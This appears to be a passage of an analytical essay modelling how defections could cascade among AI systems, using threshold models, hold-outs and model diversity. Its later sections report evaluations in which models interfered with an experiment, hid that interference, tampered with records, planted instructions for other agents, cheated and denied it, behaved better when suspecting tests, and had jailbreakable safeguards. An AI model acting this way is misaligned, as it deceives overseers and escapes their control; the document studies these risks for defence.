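Giving every system more neighbours has two opposing effects on κ. Each system can pass a defection to more others, but a lone defector is a smaller share of each system's neighbours. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal worked out which effect is larger as the average number of neighbours z becomes large. They used rescaled Beta-distributed thresholds so that they could change the distribution's shape while keeping its mean fixed.

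Since F(x) is roughly proportional to x^α near zero, the chance that a system with about z neighbours is vulnerable falls in proportion to z^(−α). The number of links it can use grows in proportion to z. Together these give

κ ≈ C z^(1 − α),

where C is a constant that depends on the distribution. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of neighbours doubles κ, so more connections help the cascade. If α is 2, doubling the number of neighbours halves κ, and a sufficiently connected network is safe from a tiny seed.

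At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and κ converges to β/[(1 + β)m], where m is the mean threshold. This limit does not depend on how the neighbours are distributed. With β = 3 and m = 0.25 it equals 3, the same value as when every system observes all the others. The boundary at α = 1 matches the one in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*.

The boundary describes networks with very many links, so it can't show that a network with a moderate number is safe from cascades. When α is above 1, κ can still exceed 1 over a middle range of connectivity, as in Watts's simulations. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal also find a second boundary, which depends on the distribution of neighbours too. On one side of it, κ declines in dense networks because members with low thresholds are scarce. On the other side, κ declines because members with few neighbours are scarce.

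When thresholds follow a bell curve, their density at zero matters more than the curve's width, because κ approaches that density as each system's number of neighbours grows. For a curve centred on 0.2 and cut off at 0 and 1, so that it contains no instigators, the limiting κ is 0.003 for a spread of 0.05, 0.55 for a spread of 0.1 and 1.2 for a spread of 0.15. At a spread of 0.1, an organisation could reduce the danger from a tiny seed by letting its systems see more of one another, which lowers κ from about 1.5 with eight neighbours each to about 0.9 with twenty. This wouldn't work at a spread of 0.15, because κ stays above 1 however many neighbours each system has.

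Over this range, widening the curve raises its density at zero. But once the spread of a full bell curve exceeds its mean, widening it further lowers the density at zero, because thresholds move out to the extremes.

### Systems that work in teams

AI agents often work in teams, and an agent might react more to what a whole team does than to what any one colleague does. The model in Chen and colleagues has two thresholds. A team becomes active when a large enough share of its members are active, and a member becomes active when a large enough share of its teams are active. The branching number is the product of two factors, one for how members pass activity to teams and one for how teams pass it to members.

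Suppose each agent belongs to three teams of five, and one defector is enough to tip a team. The tipped team exposes the defector's four colleagues, and each colleague who joins can tip two other teams, so κ = 8F(1/3). With a mean threshold of 0.5, κ is 0.4 at a spread of 0.1 and 1.6 at a spread of 0.2, so more varied thresholds also raise the risk of cascades among teams. Chen and colleagues repeated Watts's comparison with spreads of 0.05 and 0.1 and also found that cascades became possible over a wider range of conditions.

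A minimum can also be set at the team level. If a team of five becomes active only when more than a fifth of its members have defected, one defector can't activate it, and κ is zero whatever the agents' own thresholds are. In a case where teams had two members on average, raising the team threshold from 0.25 to 0.251 sharply shrank the region where cascades were possible, because a single member could no longer activate a team of four.

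### Where the condition stops applying

All these results assume that only a tiny fraction of systems, called seeds, defect at first. Watts suggests that a thousandth of the network is small enough. In the eight-neighbour network with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05, κ is only 0.47, yet if about one system in 200, scattered at random, defected simultaneously, nearly all of a large network would follow. This happens because the small cascades meet, and systems that would have ignored one defecting neighbour see two. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) gives a simulated case with 4,500 members and an average of 11.5 neighbours, where one seed did nothing but about 215 seeds succeeded roughly a fifth of the time. The change from too few seeds to enough was fairly sudden. A κ below 1 is therefore little reassurance if a shared flaw could make many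 systems defect at once.

The formula also assumes that a network has few short loops. Real teams have many, since two agents that work with a third often work with each other. Loops can give a system two defecting neighbours where the formula assumes one. Lelarge cites a network in which each system has eight neighbours and a finite group of defectors can take over at common thresholds of up to 3/8. In a random network with the same number of neighbours, the limit is 1/8. A minimum threshold of 0.2 would still stop a lone defector in the network Lelarge cites, but not a well-placed group. More loops can also make the expected cascade smaller, and Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, derive a criterion for when they increase its size and when they reduce it.

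Random networks also have no pattern in who is linked to whom. On Moltbook, the busiest agents mostly interact with less connected ones, and *Degree Correlations Amplify the Growth of Cascades in Networks* (2018) finds that such patterns can make cascades grow faster. Links in Watts's model run both ways, but Holtz found that only about a fifth of the links on Moltbook did.

A further assumption is that a system's threshold is unrelated to its position in the network. An organisation might break this assumption deliberately by giving coordinating jobs to its most cautious models, or accidentally by giving them to its most responsive ones. Suppose half of the systems have two neighbours and half have eight, and half have a threshold of 0.1 and half have 0.3. With this same spread of thresholds, κ is 3 if the thresholds are assigned at random, 0.2 if the well-connected systems all get the higher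 threshold, and 5.8 if they all get the lower one.

*Correlations between thresholds and degrees* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2017) confirms this in larger calculations. Under a rule like Watts's, giving the higher thresholds to the members with more neighbours made cascades smaller without changing the overall mix of thresholds. The cascades also tended to develop more slowly, which leaves more time to intervene. But the effect of spread became harder to predict, because small increases in spread could make the final size of the cascade jump several times, where it would normally jump once and then slowly decline. Under a different rule, in which a failing member divides a fixed load among its neighbours, it was better to give the higher thresholds to the members with few neighbours. An organisation would need to know how its systems influence one another before deciding where to put the cautious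 ones.

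## When does a wider spread contain a cascade instead?

Widening a bell curve of thresholds creates hold-outs as well as instigators. The hold-outs have made little difference in the examples so far, because most began with a handful of defectors and had few thresholds that the cascade couldn't reach. Hold-outs matter more when many systems defect at the start, or when there are enough of them to keep defection below the other systems' thresholds.

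Consider two groups of 100 systems that all observe one another. In the first, every system has a threshold of 30%. In the second, 75 systems have a threshold of 10% and 25 have a threshold of 90%, so the average is also 30%. An outside event, such as an attack, then makes a representative sample of each group defect.

| Systems that defect at the start | Final number if all thresholds are 30% | Final number if thresholds are 10% and 90% |
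|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 78 |
| 32 | 100 | 83 |

A seed of 12 is too small to make identical systems defect, but in the mixed group it makes every system with a threshold of 10% defect. A seed of 32 makes all the identical systems defect at once, while in the mixed group 17 systems with a threshold of 90% never defect. So the same spread adds 66 defections with the smaller seed and prevents 17 with the larger one.

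### Small seeds and large seeds

A seed fits easily into the threshold rule. Como, Rossi and Fagnani (2018), in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks*, prove that systems that have already defected can be treated as if their threshold were zero. If a random share s of the systems forms the seed and everyone observes everyone else, the rule becomes

r(t + 1) = s + (1 − s) F[r(t)].

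The *critical seed* is the smallest seed that starts a global cascade. In *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013) simulated networks in which all members had the same threshold. They found a critical seed for every threshold below 1, and the cascade jumped from small to global when the seed passed that size. The more neighbours each member had, the closer the critical seed came to the threshold.

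If every system has a threshold of 50% and observes all the others, half of them must defect before the rest follow. When thresholds follow a bell curve with the same mean, the critical seed is 39% for a spread of 5 percentage points, 30% for 10 and 23% for 15. The seed can be smaller than the average threshold because systems with lower thresholds join first, and their defections count toward the thresholds of the rest. In a 2025 review of simulations and experiments on social change, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues found evidence for a tipping point near 25% of the population. An operator shouldn't treat that figure as a constant, since the critical seed in this example ranges from 23% to 50% with the same average threshold.

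*The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* (Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough study of spread and seed size together. The researchers drew thresholds from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1 so that nobody would activate unprompted. They varied the spread from zero, where all thresholds are identical, to about 0.29, where thresholds are distributed evenly between 0 and 1. They then activated randomly chosen members one at a time and averaged the results over a thousand repetitions.

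They used four networks, two artificial and two real. The artificial networks each had 10,000 members with an average of ten neighbours. One had purely random links, and the other had a few very well-connected members. The real networks were a friendship network of 921 high-school students and a Facebook network of about 4,000 people, who had 43 neighbours on average.

A wider spread always made the cascade larger when the seed was small, but with a large seed the cascade first grew with the spread and then shrank. All four networks showed this rise and fall, although the spread that produced the largest cascade depended on the network and the seed. Karampourniotis and colleagues explain that a large seed would have recruited most of the low-threshold members anyway, so having more of these members adds little, while the extra high-threshold members stop the cascade.

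The approximation they used for the artificial networks shows how big the two effects can be. The figures below are for a large random network where every system has exactly ten neighbours and the mean threshold is 0.5. The final shares include the seed.

| Spread (percentage points) | Final share after a 5% seed | Final share after a 25% seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 20 | 7% | more than 99% |
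| 29 (evenly spread) | 38% | 83% |

With evenly spread thresholds and a 25% seed, 17% of the systems never defect, even though no threshold is above 100%. A system with ten neighbours and a threshold above 90% defects only after all ten have. If two such systems are neighbours, neither can defect before the other, so neither ever does unless at least one of them is in the seed.

Widening the spread from 20 points to 29 protects only about one system in six after the large seed, and it makes the cascade from the small seed more than five times as big. An organisation would want the wider spread only if it expected attacks or shared flaws to hit many systems at once, and if it valued keeping 17% of its systems under control.

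Karampourniotis and colleagues also found that, in the larger-seed cases, going from identical thresholds to very slightly varied ones cut the cascade sharply. A member with ten neighbours and a threshold of exactly 0.5 needs five active neighbours, but one with a threshold slightly above 0.5 needs six, and even a tiny spread puts about half of the members above 0.5. This drop results from choosing exactly 0.5, so it is weak evidence about diversity in general.

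### From a jump to a gradual increase

Karampourniotis and colleagues found that the critical seed shrank as the spread grew, up to 0.15, the widest spread at which they measured it. At a wide enough spread, there was no critical seed. To find where it disappeared, they measured the largest jump that one more seed could cause in artificial networks of increasing size. With a spread of 0 or 0.24, the jump was the same share of the network at every size. With a spread of 0.26, that share shrank as the network grew, so the jump would vanish in a very large network.

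The jump vanishes because spreading out the thresholds flattens the curve F, and a jump is possible only if F is somewhere steeper than the 45-degree line. Partial observation flattens F further. The share of defectors among a system's ten neighbours differs by chance from the share in the whole network, so some systems see too high a share and join early, while others see too low a share and join late.

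With evenly spread thresholds, Karampourniotis and colleagues derive an exact formula from their approximation. If z is the average number of neighbours and every system has at least one, the final share is

S = s + s(1 − s) / [1 − (1 − s)(z − 1)/z].

With ten neighbours on average, a seed of 5% leads to a final share of 38%, a seed of 10% to 57% and a seed of 15% to 69%, so each additional 5 percentage points of seed adds less to the final share. After a 5% seed, each round of defections is about 15% smaller than the last, so an operator who saw the first few rounds could estimate where the cascade would end. This estimate would be much less reliable just past the critical spread, where a growing cascade can at first look as if it is dying out.

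A wide spread can therefore reduce the third kind of risk, suddenness, while making a small incident more likely to grow. The cascade's final size increases gradually with the size of the seed, but a 5% seed still produces a cascade more than seven times its size.

### How many hold-outs are enough?

Widening a bell curve of thresholds is an inefficient way to add hold-outs, because it also adds instigators. Suppose every system observes all the others and the mean threshold is 25%. To keep the final share of defectors down to 75%, the spread would have to be about 74 percentage points, and 37% of the systems would then defect unprompted.

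Adding hold-outs directly works much better. The bell curve with a mean of 25% and a spread of 15 points led every system to defect. If an organisation replaces a random 30% of these systems with ones that never join, the remaining 70% all still defect, but if it replaces 40%, the cascade stops at 7%. In this population, the outcome changes at about 37% hold-outs. Hold-outs also count as systems that haven't defected, which keeps the visible share of defectors below the other systems' thresholds.

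These replacements widen the spread, yet the cascade becomes much smaller, because all of the added variety is on the cautious side.

*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* divides a population into people who are certain to act, people who might act if others do, and people who never will. Participation could rise suddenly only if the first two groups together made up more than roughly half of the population. Below that level, the final share of people acting changed smoothly as the number certain to act grew.

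In a sparse network, hold-outs also block the paths that a cascade would follow. If a share h of the systems, chosen at random, never join, the branching number is multiplied by 1 − h. The eight-neighbour network with a mean threshold of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1 had a branching number of 1.59, so it would need about 37% hold-outs to be safe from a tiny seed. If every system followed a single defecting neighbour, the network would need 86% hold-outs.

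### Which systems defect first

So far the seed has been a random sample. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Efferson, Vogt and Fehr study seeds that aren't random. They model campaigns to end female genital cutting, in which a policymaker persuades some families to abandon the practice and hopes that others will follow. Their work consists of mathematics and simulations informed by field research.

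The shape of the threshold distribution before the campaign had by far the largest effect. Change spread widely if most families had low thresholds, whatever the policymaker did, and hardly spread if most had high thresholds. The size and choice of the seed mattered only when the distribution was close to symmetric.

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr also prove that, for a seed of a given size, choosing the families most willing to change never leads more of the others to follow than choosing families at random, and often leads fewer to follow. A seed of willing families leaves fewer people to follow because it includes those who would have followed anyway. Choosing the most resistant families works at least as well as choosing at random, provided the campaign persuades them.

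The same thing happens in the mixed group of 100 systems, with thresholds of 10% and 90%. If 32 of the low-threshold systems defect first, the total reaches 75. If only 12 of the high-threshold systems defect first, it reaches 87. *When norm change hurts* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a small intervention aimed at one segment of a mixed population can have more effect than a large one aimed at another.

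When systems defect on their own, those most ready to defect will usually go first, which is the least dangerous case for a given number of defectors. An attacker who can take over cautious systems is more dangerous, because each takeover adds a defector and removes a hold-out. An organisation that relies on hold-outs should therefore protect them especially well against attack.

Grouping similar systems together can either contain a cascade or help it spread. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, change usually spread less when people mostly associated with others of similar attitudes, because it got stuck in one part of the population. But when the seed was small and either random or made up of willing people, some grouping helped change spread, because it could take hold in one receptive part before moving on. A company that puts all its more suggestible agents on one team may limit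 the damage from a large attack but give a small incident a place to grow.

### Behaviour that varies from run to run

All of these calculations assume that a system always defects when the share of defectors reaches its threshold and never before. Macy and Evtushenko model people who sometimes depart from their thresholds. They distinguish cascades that fail because there are too few instigators (a start-up problem) from those that fail because too many people resist (a follow-up problem). When they ran their model across the full range of means and spreads from 0 to 99, noise often solved the start-up problem because some people acted by mistake and others with low thresholds followed them.

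One test used a strict threshold and a flat 3% chance of error, instead of the smooth probability curve, to check that the mistakes themselves were responsible. Cascades still got past the gaps in the distribution. With a bell-curve distribution, noise never stopped a cascade that would have succeeded without it.

Their results for evenly spread thresholds are less one-sided. Under the strict rule, removing one randomly chosen person from Granovetter's original crowd stopped the riot at the missing threshold, so the riot was equally likely to end at any size. With noise, the average riot still involved about half the crowd, but individual riots clustered around that size. Some riots that would have drawn in nearly everyone must therefore have ended up smaller, which was possible because people in the noisy model could also drop out by mistake.

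A gap in the thresholds is a safeguard only if it is wide compared with the noise in the decisions of the systems on either side of it. Without noise, the earlier group, in which half of the systems had a threshold of 5% and half had 45%, was safe from a lone defector. With Macy and Evtushenko's formula and m = 0.2, a system with a threshold of 5% has a 27% chance of defecting when nobody else has. On average, 13% of the group defects in the first period, 42% in the second, 68% in the third and 99% in the fourth. With much less noise (m = 1), on average less than 1% of a large group of this kind defects.

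High thresholds also become less reliable. With the seed of 32 in the first table, 83 systems defected and 17 with a threshold of 90% held out. At m = 0.2, each of those 17 would have a 20% chance of joining in the next period, and the number of defectors would climb to about 96. Only systems whose thresholds are well above any level the cascade can reach, or that won't join at all, will reliably hold out.

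Language models usually have some randomness of this kind, so a system tested only once could have a different threshold on the next run. Operators can reduce the randomness by making a model always pick its most probable word, but copies in the same situation will then tend to act alike, which can produce a larger seed if they share a flaw.

It also matters whether defection can be reversed. Macy and Evtushenko's model lets people drop out because otherwise random mistakes would eventually make everyone active. Some AI defections may be permanent, since an agent that has leaked a password can't take it back. Suppose each system has a 0.1% chance per period of defecting at random. If operators take 50 periods to find and reset a defector, about 5% of the systems will be defectors at any time, even if none of them influence one another. If operators take 5 periods, about 0.5% will be. Resetting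 defectors quickly could therefore keep random defections from adding up to a critical seed.

### Experiments with people

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model on 1,020 students in 54 small societies, most of which had 20 members. In each period a computer paired the members at random, and each chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, but one by one their payoffs changed to favour green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was higher for the one with the less common colour. Switching early was therefore costly even after everyone preferred green.

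The researchers calculated a tipping point, which is the share of others who must have switched before a person who expected to influence nobody would gain by switching. When the payoffs put the tipping point at 43%, none of the six societies changed to green. At 30% all six did, and at 23% five of six did. In another six societies, the members set the penalty themselves, high enough to put the tipping point at 40% on average, and only one society changed. The threshold model predicted the outcome correctly in 23 of these 24 societies.

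This is good evidence for thresholds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because changing the payoffs also changed the average threshold. At a tipping point of 43%, the fitted model implies individual thresholds with a mean of about 31% and a spread of about 13 points. That is below the critical spread for that mean, about 16 points, so the bell-curve calculation also predicts that these societies would stay with blue. In Andreoni and colleagues' own simulations, change was likewise somewhat more likely in more varied societies, but they didn't test this with participants.

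In another treatment, again with the tipping point at 43%, Andreoni and colleagues offered a reward to the four people who had chosen the eventually dominant colour for longest. A group of instigators formed in all six societies, but only three societies changed. The researchers explain that the reward motivated the boldest people but not the slightly less bold, who also had to switch for the society to change. A poll of everyone's preferences, from which people learned that others were ready too, led to change in five of six societies. AI agents that can announce their intentions to one another might have a similar advantage over agents that only see what others have done.

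Constantino, Weber and colleagues, in *Social tipping and its potentially detrimental consequences in heterogeneous populations*, come closer to testing the effect of difference itself. They assigned different payoffs to 1,400 online participants, who played repeated games that rewarded them for making the same choice. Once a group had settled on one choice, the researchers changed some members' incentives, varying how many they targeted and which ones. Differences in preferences significantly affected whether the rest followed, and in some situations sharply limited the effect of a small intervention, as the models predict when too few people are ready to follow.

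People may also resist because of what a choice represents. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar experiment around the 2020 US elections, reported in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. They changed the incentives for a random half of each group, a very large seed. Groups whose choices had neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm. When the labels were partisan images, groups tended to remain in costly disagreement, even though the images had no effect on payoffs.

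None of these experiments varied the spread of thresholds while holding the mean fixed, so the evidence for that effect still comes from mathematics and simulation. The table below summarizes those results. Each row shows the effect of widening the spread at a fixed mean, except the last, where adding hold-outs also raises the mean.

| Condition | Chance of a global cascade | Final size | Suddenness |
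|---|---|---|---|
| Mean threshold too high for the seed to move identical systems | Rises if the added low thresholds are closely spaced | Rises, often in one jump | A jump at moderate spreads, a gradual increase at very wide ones |
| Mean threshold low enough for one defector to move identical systems | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Slower |
| Seed large enough to move identical systems | Little change | Falls if some thresholds are out of reach | Slower |
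| Wider spread increases the density of thresholds near zero | Rises | Rises if other thresholds follow closely | Starts sooner |
| Wider spread leaves no thresholds near zero, and behaviour has little noise | Stays at zero for a lone defector | Unchanged for a lone defector | Unchanged |
| Wider spread comes only from added hold-outs | Falls, and can drop to zero | At most the share that can join | The jump shrinks or disappears |

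## Does every additional model add a weak link?

Spread and hold-outs determine how far a defection travels. Whether there is a defection to begin with depends partly on how many distinct models an organisation runs. The argument that more models make one likelier has three premises:

1. Each distinct model has some chance, p, of being faulty, meaning that it is either misaligned (disposed to act against its operators) or easy for an attacker to exploit.
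2. These chances are at least partly independent, so a new model can be faulty even if all the existing ones are sound.
3. One faulty model is enough to supply a seed.

If the chances are equal and fully independent, all K models are sound with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one is faulty is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Similarly, the lowest activation threshold tends to fall as the number of models, K, grows. Suppose all copies of a model share one threshold, and each model's threshold is drawn independently from the same distribution, with cumulative distribution function F. The lowest threshold is above x only if all K of them are, which has probability (1 − F(x))^K. If thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest one averages 1/(K + 1). For ten thresholds drawn from a normal distribution, it averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

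| Distinct models | Chance that at least one is faulty, if p = 5% | Average lowest threshold, evenly spread | Average lowest threshold, bell curve with mean 25% and spread 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 3% |

The typical model is equally cautious in every row, but the least cautious model becomes steadily less so. At a spread of 15 points, the lowest of twenty thresholds averages less than zero, so an organisation with twenty models would probably have at least one instigator.

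Real models have unequal chances of being faulty, so the chance that at least one is faulty depends mostly on the *weak link*, the distinct model most likely to defect or easiest to exploit. With nine models that each have a 1% chance of being faulty, that overall chance is about 9%. Adding a tenth model with a 30% chance raises it to about 36%.

Adding a model can never lower the chance that at least one is faulty, no matter how good the new model is or how closely its faults match those of the others. An organisation can lower that chance by replacing models, however. For example, swapping one model that has a 10% chance of being faulty for five that each have a 1% chance halves the risk to about 5%.

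### A smaller share for each model

An obvious reply is that a faulty model in a varied population controls fewer systems. If ten models each run a tenth of the systems, and each has an independent 5% chance (p) of being faulty, the expected share of faulty systems is 5%, the same as with one model. With one model, there is a 5% chance that every system is faulty. With ten, there is a 40% chance that some are, and when that happens, an eighth of all systems are faulty on average. Adding models therefore makes failures smaller but more frequent, which helps only if defection doesn't spread from a few faulty systems to the rest.

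A model's share of the copies can also understate its influence. A model that runs 2% of the systems may run all the coordinators.

The formula also assumes that a model is either faulty or sound, but a model may misbehave at random on a small fraction of its tasks. Suppose an organisation gives 1,000 tasks to a model that has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on each one. The chance of at least one incident is 63%, and it doesn't change if the organisation divides the tasks among ten models with the same rate.

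The number of models matters again if the models misbehave at different rates. Suppose nine models misbehave on 0.01% of tasks and the tenth does so on 1%, and nobody knows which is which. An organisation that picks one at random for all 1,000 tasks has a 19% chance of at least one incident. If it splits the tasks equally among all ten, the chance is 67%. The average number of incidents is about 1.1 either way, because the organisation that picks one model usually has none but occasionally has about ten.

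### The unilateralist's curse

Philosophers have studied the same arithmetic among well-meaning people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations that all want what is best for everyone and could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that spraying is too dangerous, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, so the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for all of them.

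In their model, each of N agents estimates an action's value with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four agents does is about 50%.

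Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if the voters err independently and are right more often than not. A larger group has a more accurate average but a more extreme maximum. Diversity among AI models should therefore help when a majority decides, as in the teams of five that Tieman and Markou tested, and hurt when any one model can act alone.

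This also explains the optimism of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who consider the chance that every model turns harmful. For five independent models with a 10% chance each, that chance is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one turns harmful is 41%. The first figure applies if a harmful act needs all five to agree, for example because each must approve every payment, and the second applies if each can make payments by itself.

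Agents that know about the unilateralist's curse can counter it by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case where the true value of acting averages zero and varies as much as the agents' errors in estimating it. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A developer could likewise train its model to be more reluctant to act without permission when many other models could take the same action. This would help with well-meaning models that misjudge, but a model with harmful aims would have no reason to hold back.

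*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues, by contrast, that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial in human history, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Even if this is right about people, an operator who can't yet check an AI system's judgement would want it to ask before acting.

### How much does misbehaviour vary between models?

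Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers in the same simulated jobs, running each model 20 times per simulation. In one simulation, the agent works at an AI company that is about to run an experiment the agent has objected to on ethical grounds. In another, a company founder asks the agent for help with tasks that would hide evidence of fraud.

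| Model | Runs in which it interfered with the experiment | Runs in which it tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Most of the models that interfered with the experiment told the team what they had done, which is close to what the unilateralist's curse predicts of well-intentioned agents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs. Tampering with records at a user's request is a different failure because the model is obeying someone. It is better evidence of how easily people can misuse a model than of the model's readiness to defect.

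Which model is the weak link depends on the situation. Sonnet 4.6 had trouble with the experiment but not the records, and for Grok 4.3 it was mostly the reverse, so an organisation that ran both would have been exposed to both problems. Opus 4.7 did fairly well in each situation, so using it alone would have worked better than mixing the other two. The rates are rough, however. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations that would produce failures, refined them against some models more than others, and warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models.

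Broader tests also find large differences. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, acceptance of human oversight and other behaviour. The best model passed 90% and the worst 43%. Among the 20 models in *AURA-Eval* (2026), the best acted unsafely in 17% of cases, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 37% to 52%. These tests are harder than ordinary work, so their rates don't estimate p, but they suggest that p is several times larger for some models than for others.

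Newer models aren't reliably safer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found violations in 22% to 24% of runs for the four best models and in more than half for the four worst. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the worst and ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older and either smaller or cheaper. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated businesses run by AI agents and found that the rate of misaligned emails varied more than four times as much between versions in the same model family as between the averages of different families. Some of that variation is probably chance, because some models sent as few as 21 emails. Averages also always vary less than the individual results behind them.

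If versions differ this much, an organisation that runs only one model at a time still uses many distinct models over time. If p is 5% and versions are independent, twenty successive versions would have the same 64% chance of including a faulty one as twenty models running side by side. The faulty version would also run every system until somebody replaced it.

Two strong models can differ widely in how often they take unsanctioned actions. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes 122 cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran in July 2026 with internet access switched on and some safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, and the remaining runs had none. Some agents planted instructions for other automated systems or left public messages offering to work with other agents. A model that behaves like this can start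 a cascade of defection and also try to recruit other systems into it.

Other tests have found much less. UK AISI tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging safety research, although two often refused to do the work.

### Finding a faulty model and withdrawing it

An organisation with several models can withdraw a faulty one and give its work to the others. With only one model, it would have to stop work or keep using a model it doesn't trust, so it may be slower to act on a warning.

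Withdrawal works best before deployment. Suppose p is 5% and a test catches 80% of faulty models without rejecting any sound ones. About 1% of the models that pass are faulty, so the chance that at least one of ten is faulty falls from 40% to 10%. But 10% is still about double the risk from a single untested model and ten times the risk from a single tested one.

General tests may be able to find the worst models. Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others. The main exception was self-preservation, where higher scorers tended to be worse aligned overall. This exception matters because a system that tries to avoid being shut down might plausibly join a defection. The reversal between Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 also suggests that a good average can hide a serious weakness in one situation.

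A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which recreated the UK AISI incident, found fewer unsanctioned actions in Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. These models were also much more likely to suspect an evaluation, so the investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Asking models whether they misbehaved isn't a reliable alternative, since Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models UK AISI caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks would not admit it.

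Withdrawing a model after a first defection has to happen faster than the cascade spreads, and it is incomplete for open-weight models. An organisation can delete its own copies, but UK AISI points out that developers can't monitor everyone who runs a public model or ban them from using it, and that people with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. If the organisation's agents deal with outside agents, some of those may still run the model it has withdrawn.

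### Models that an attacker can exploit

In the cases so far, a faulty model did harm only when it happened to meet the wrong situation. An attacker can instead test every model an organisation runs and choose the easiest target. Attacking the organisation is then only as hard as attacking its weakest reachable model, so each additional model either makes an attack easier or leaves the difficulty unchanged.

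The cost of breaking a model's safeguards varies widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. An organisation that picked one of these four models at random would have a one in two chance of getting one that broke. If it picked two different models, the chance of getting at least one that broke would be five in six, and with three it would be certain.

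Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models on how often a single attempt gets past their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. The difference matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have about a 50% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once, and about a 95% chance with Neon. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models performed worst in the tracker.

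A model may help a malicious user and still resist an outsider who tries to turn it against its operator. Hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task instead of its assigned one, is therefore a closer test for a cascade. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, a US government evaluation found that even DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such malicious instructions.

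Open-weight models aren't all equally easy to hijack, though. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and none succeeded. The model also withstood more attempts by expert testers than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed US models. It did worse on misuse. CAISI found that it would help develop cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with. An organisation worried about hijacking and one worried about misuse could therefore disagree about whether GLM-5.2 is a weak link.

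Running a single model has the opposite weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among the main ways in which groups of agents fail, because agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An organisation that runs only the most secure model available is harder to attack than one that runs a mixture, but a successful attack initially gives the attacker control of more systems.

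### Minimum standards

A minimum standard for every model would help most against an attacker, because it would make the weakest model harder to attack. FAR.AI published such a standard alongside its leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as built entirely from defences that other developers already use, so a developer can't easily call it impractical.

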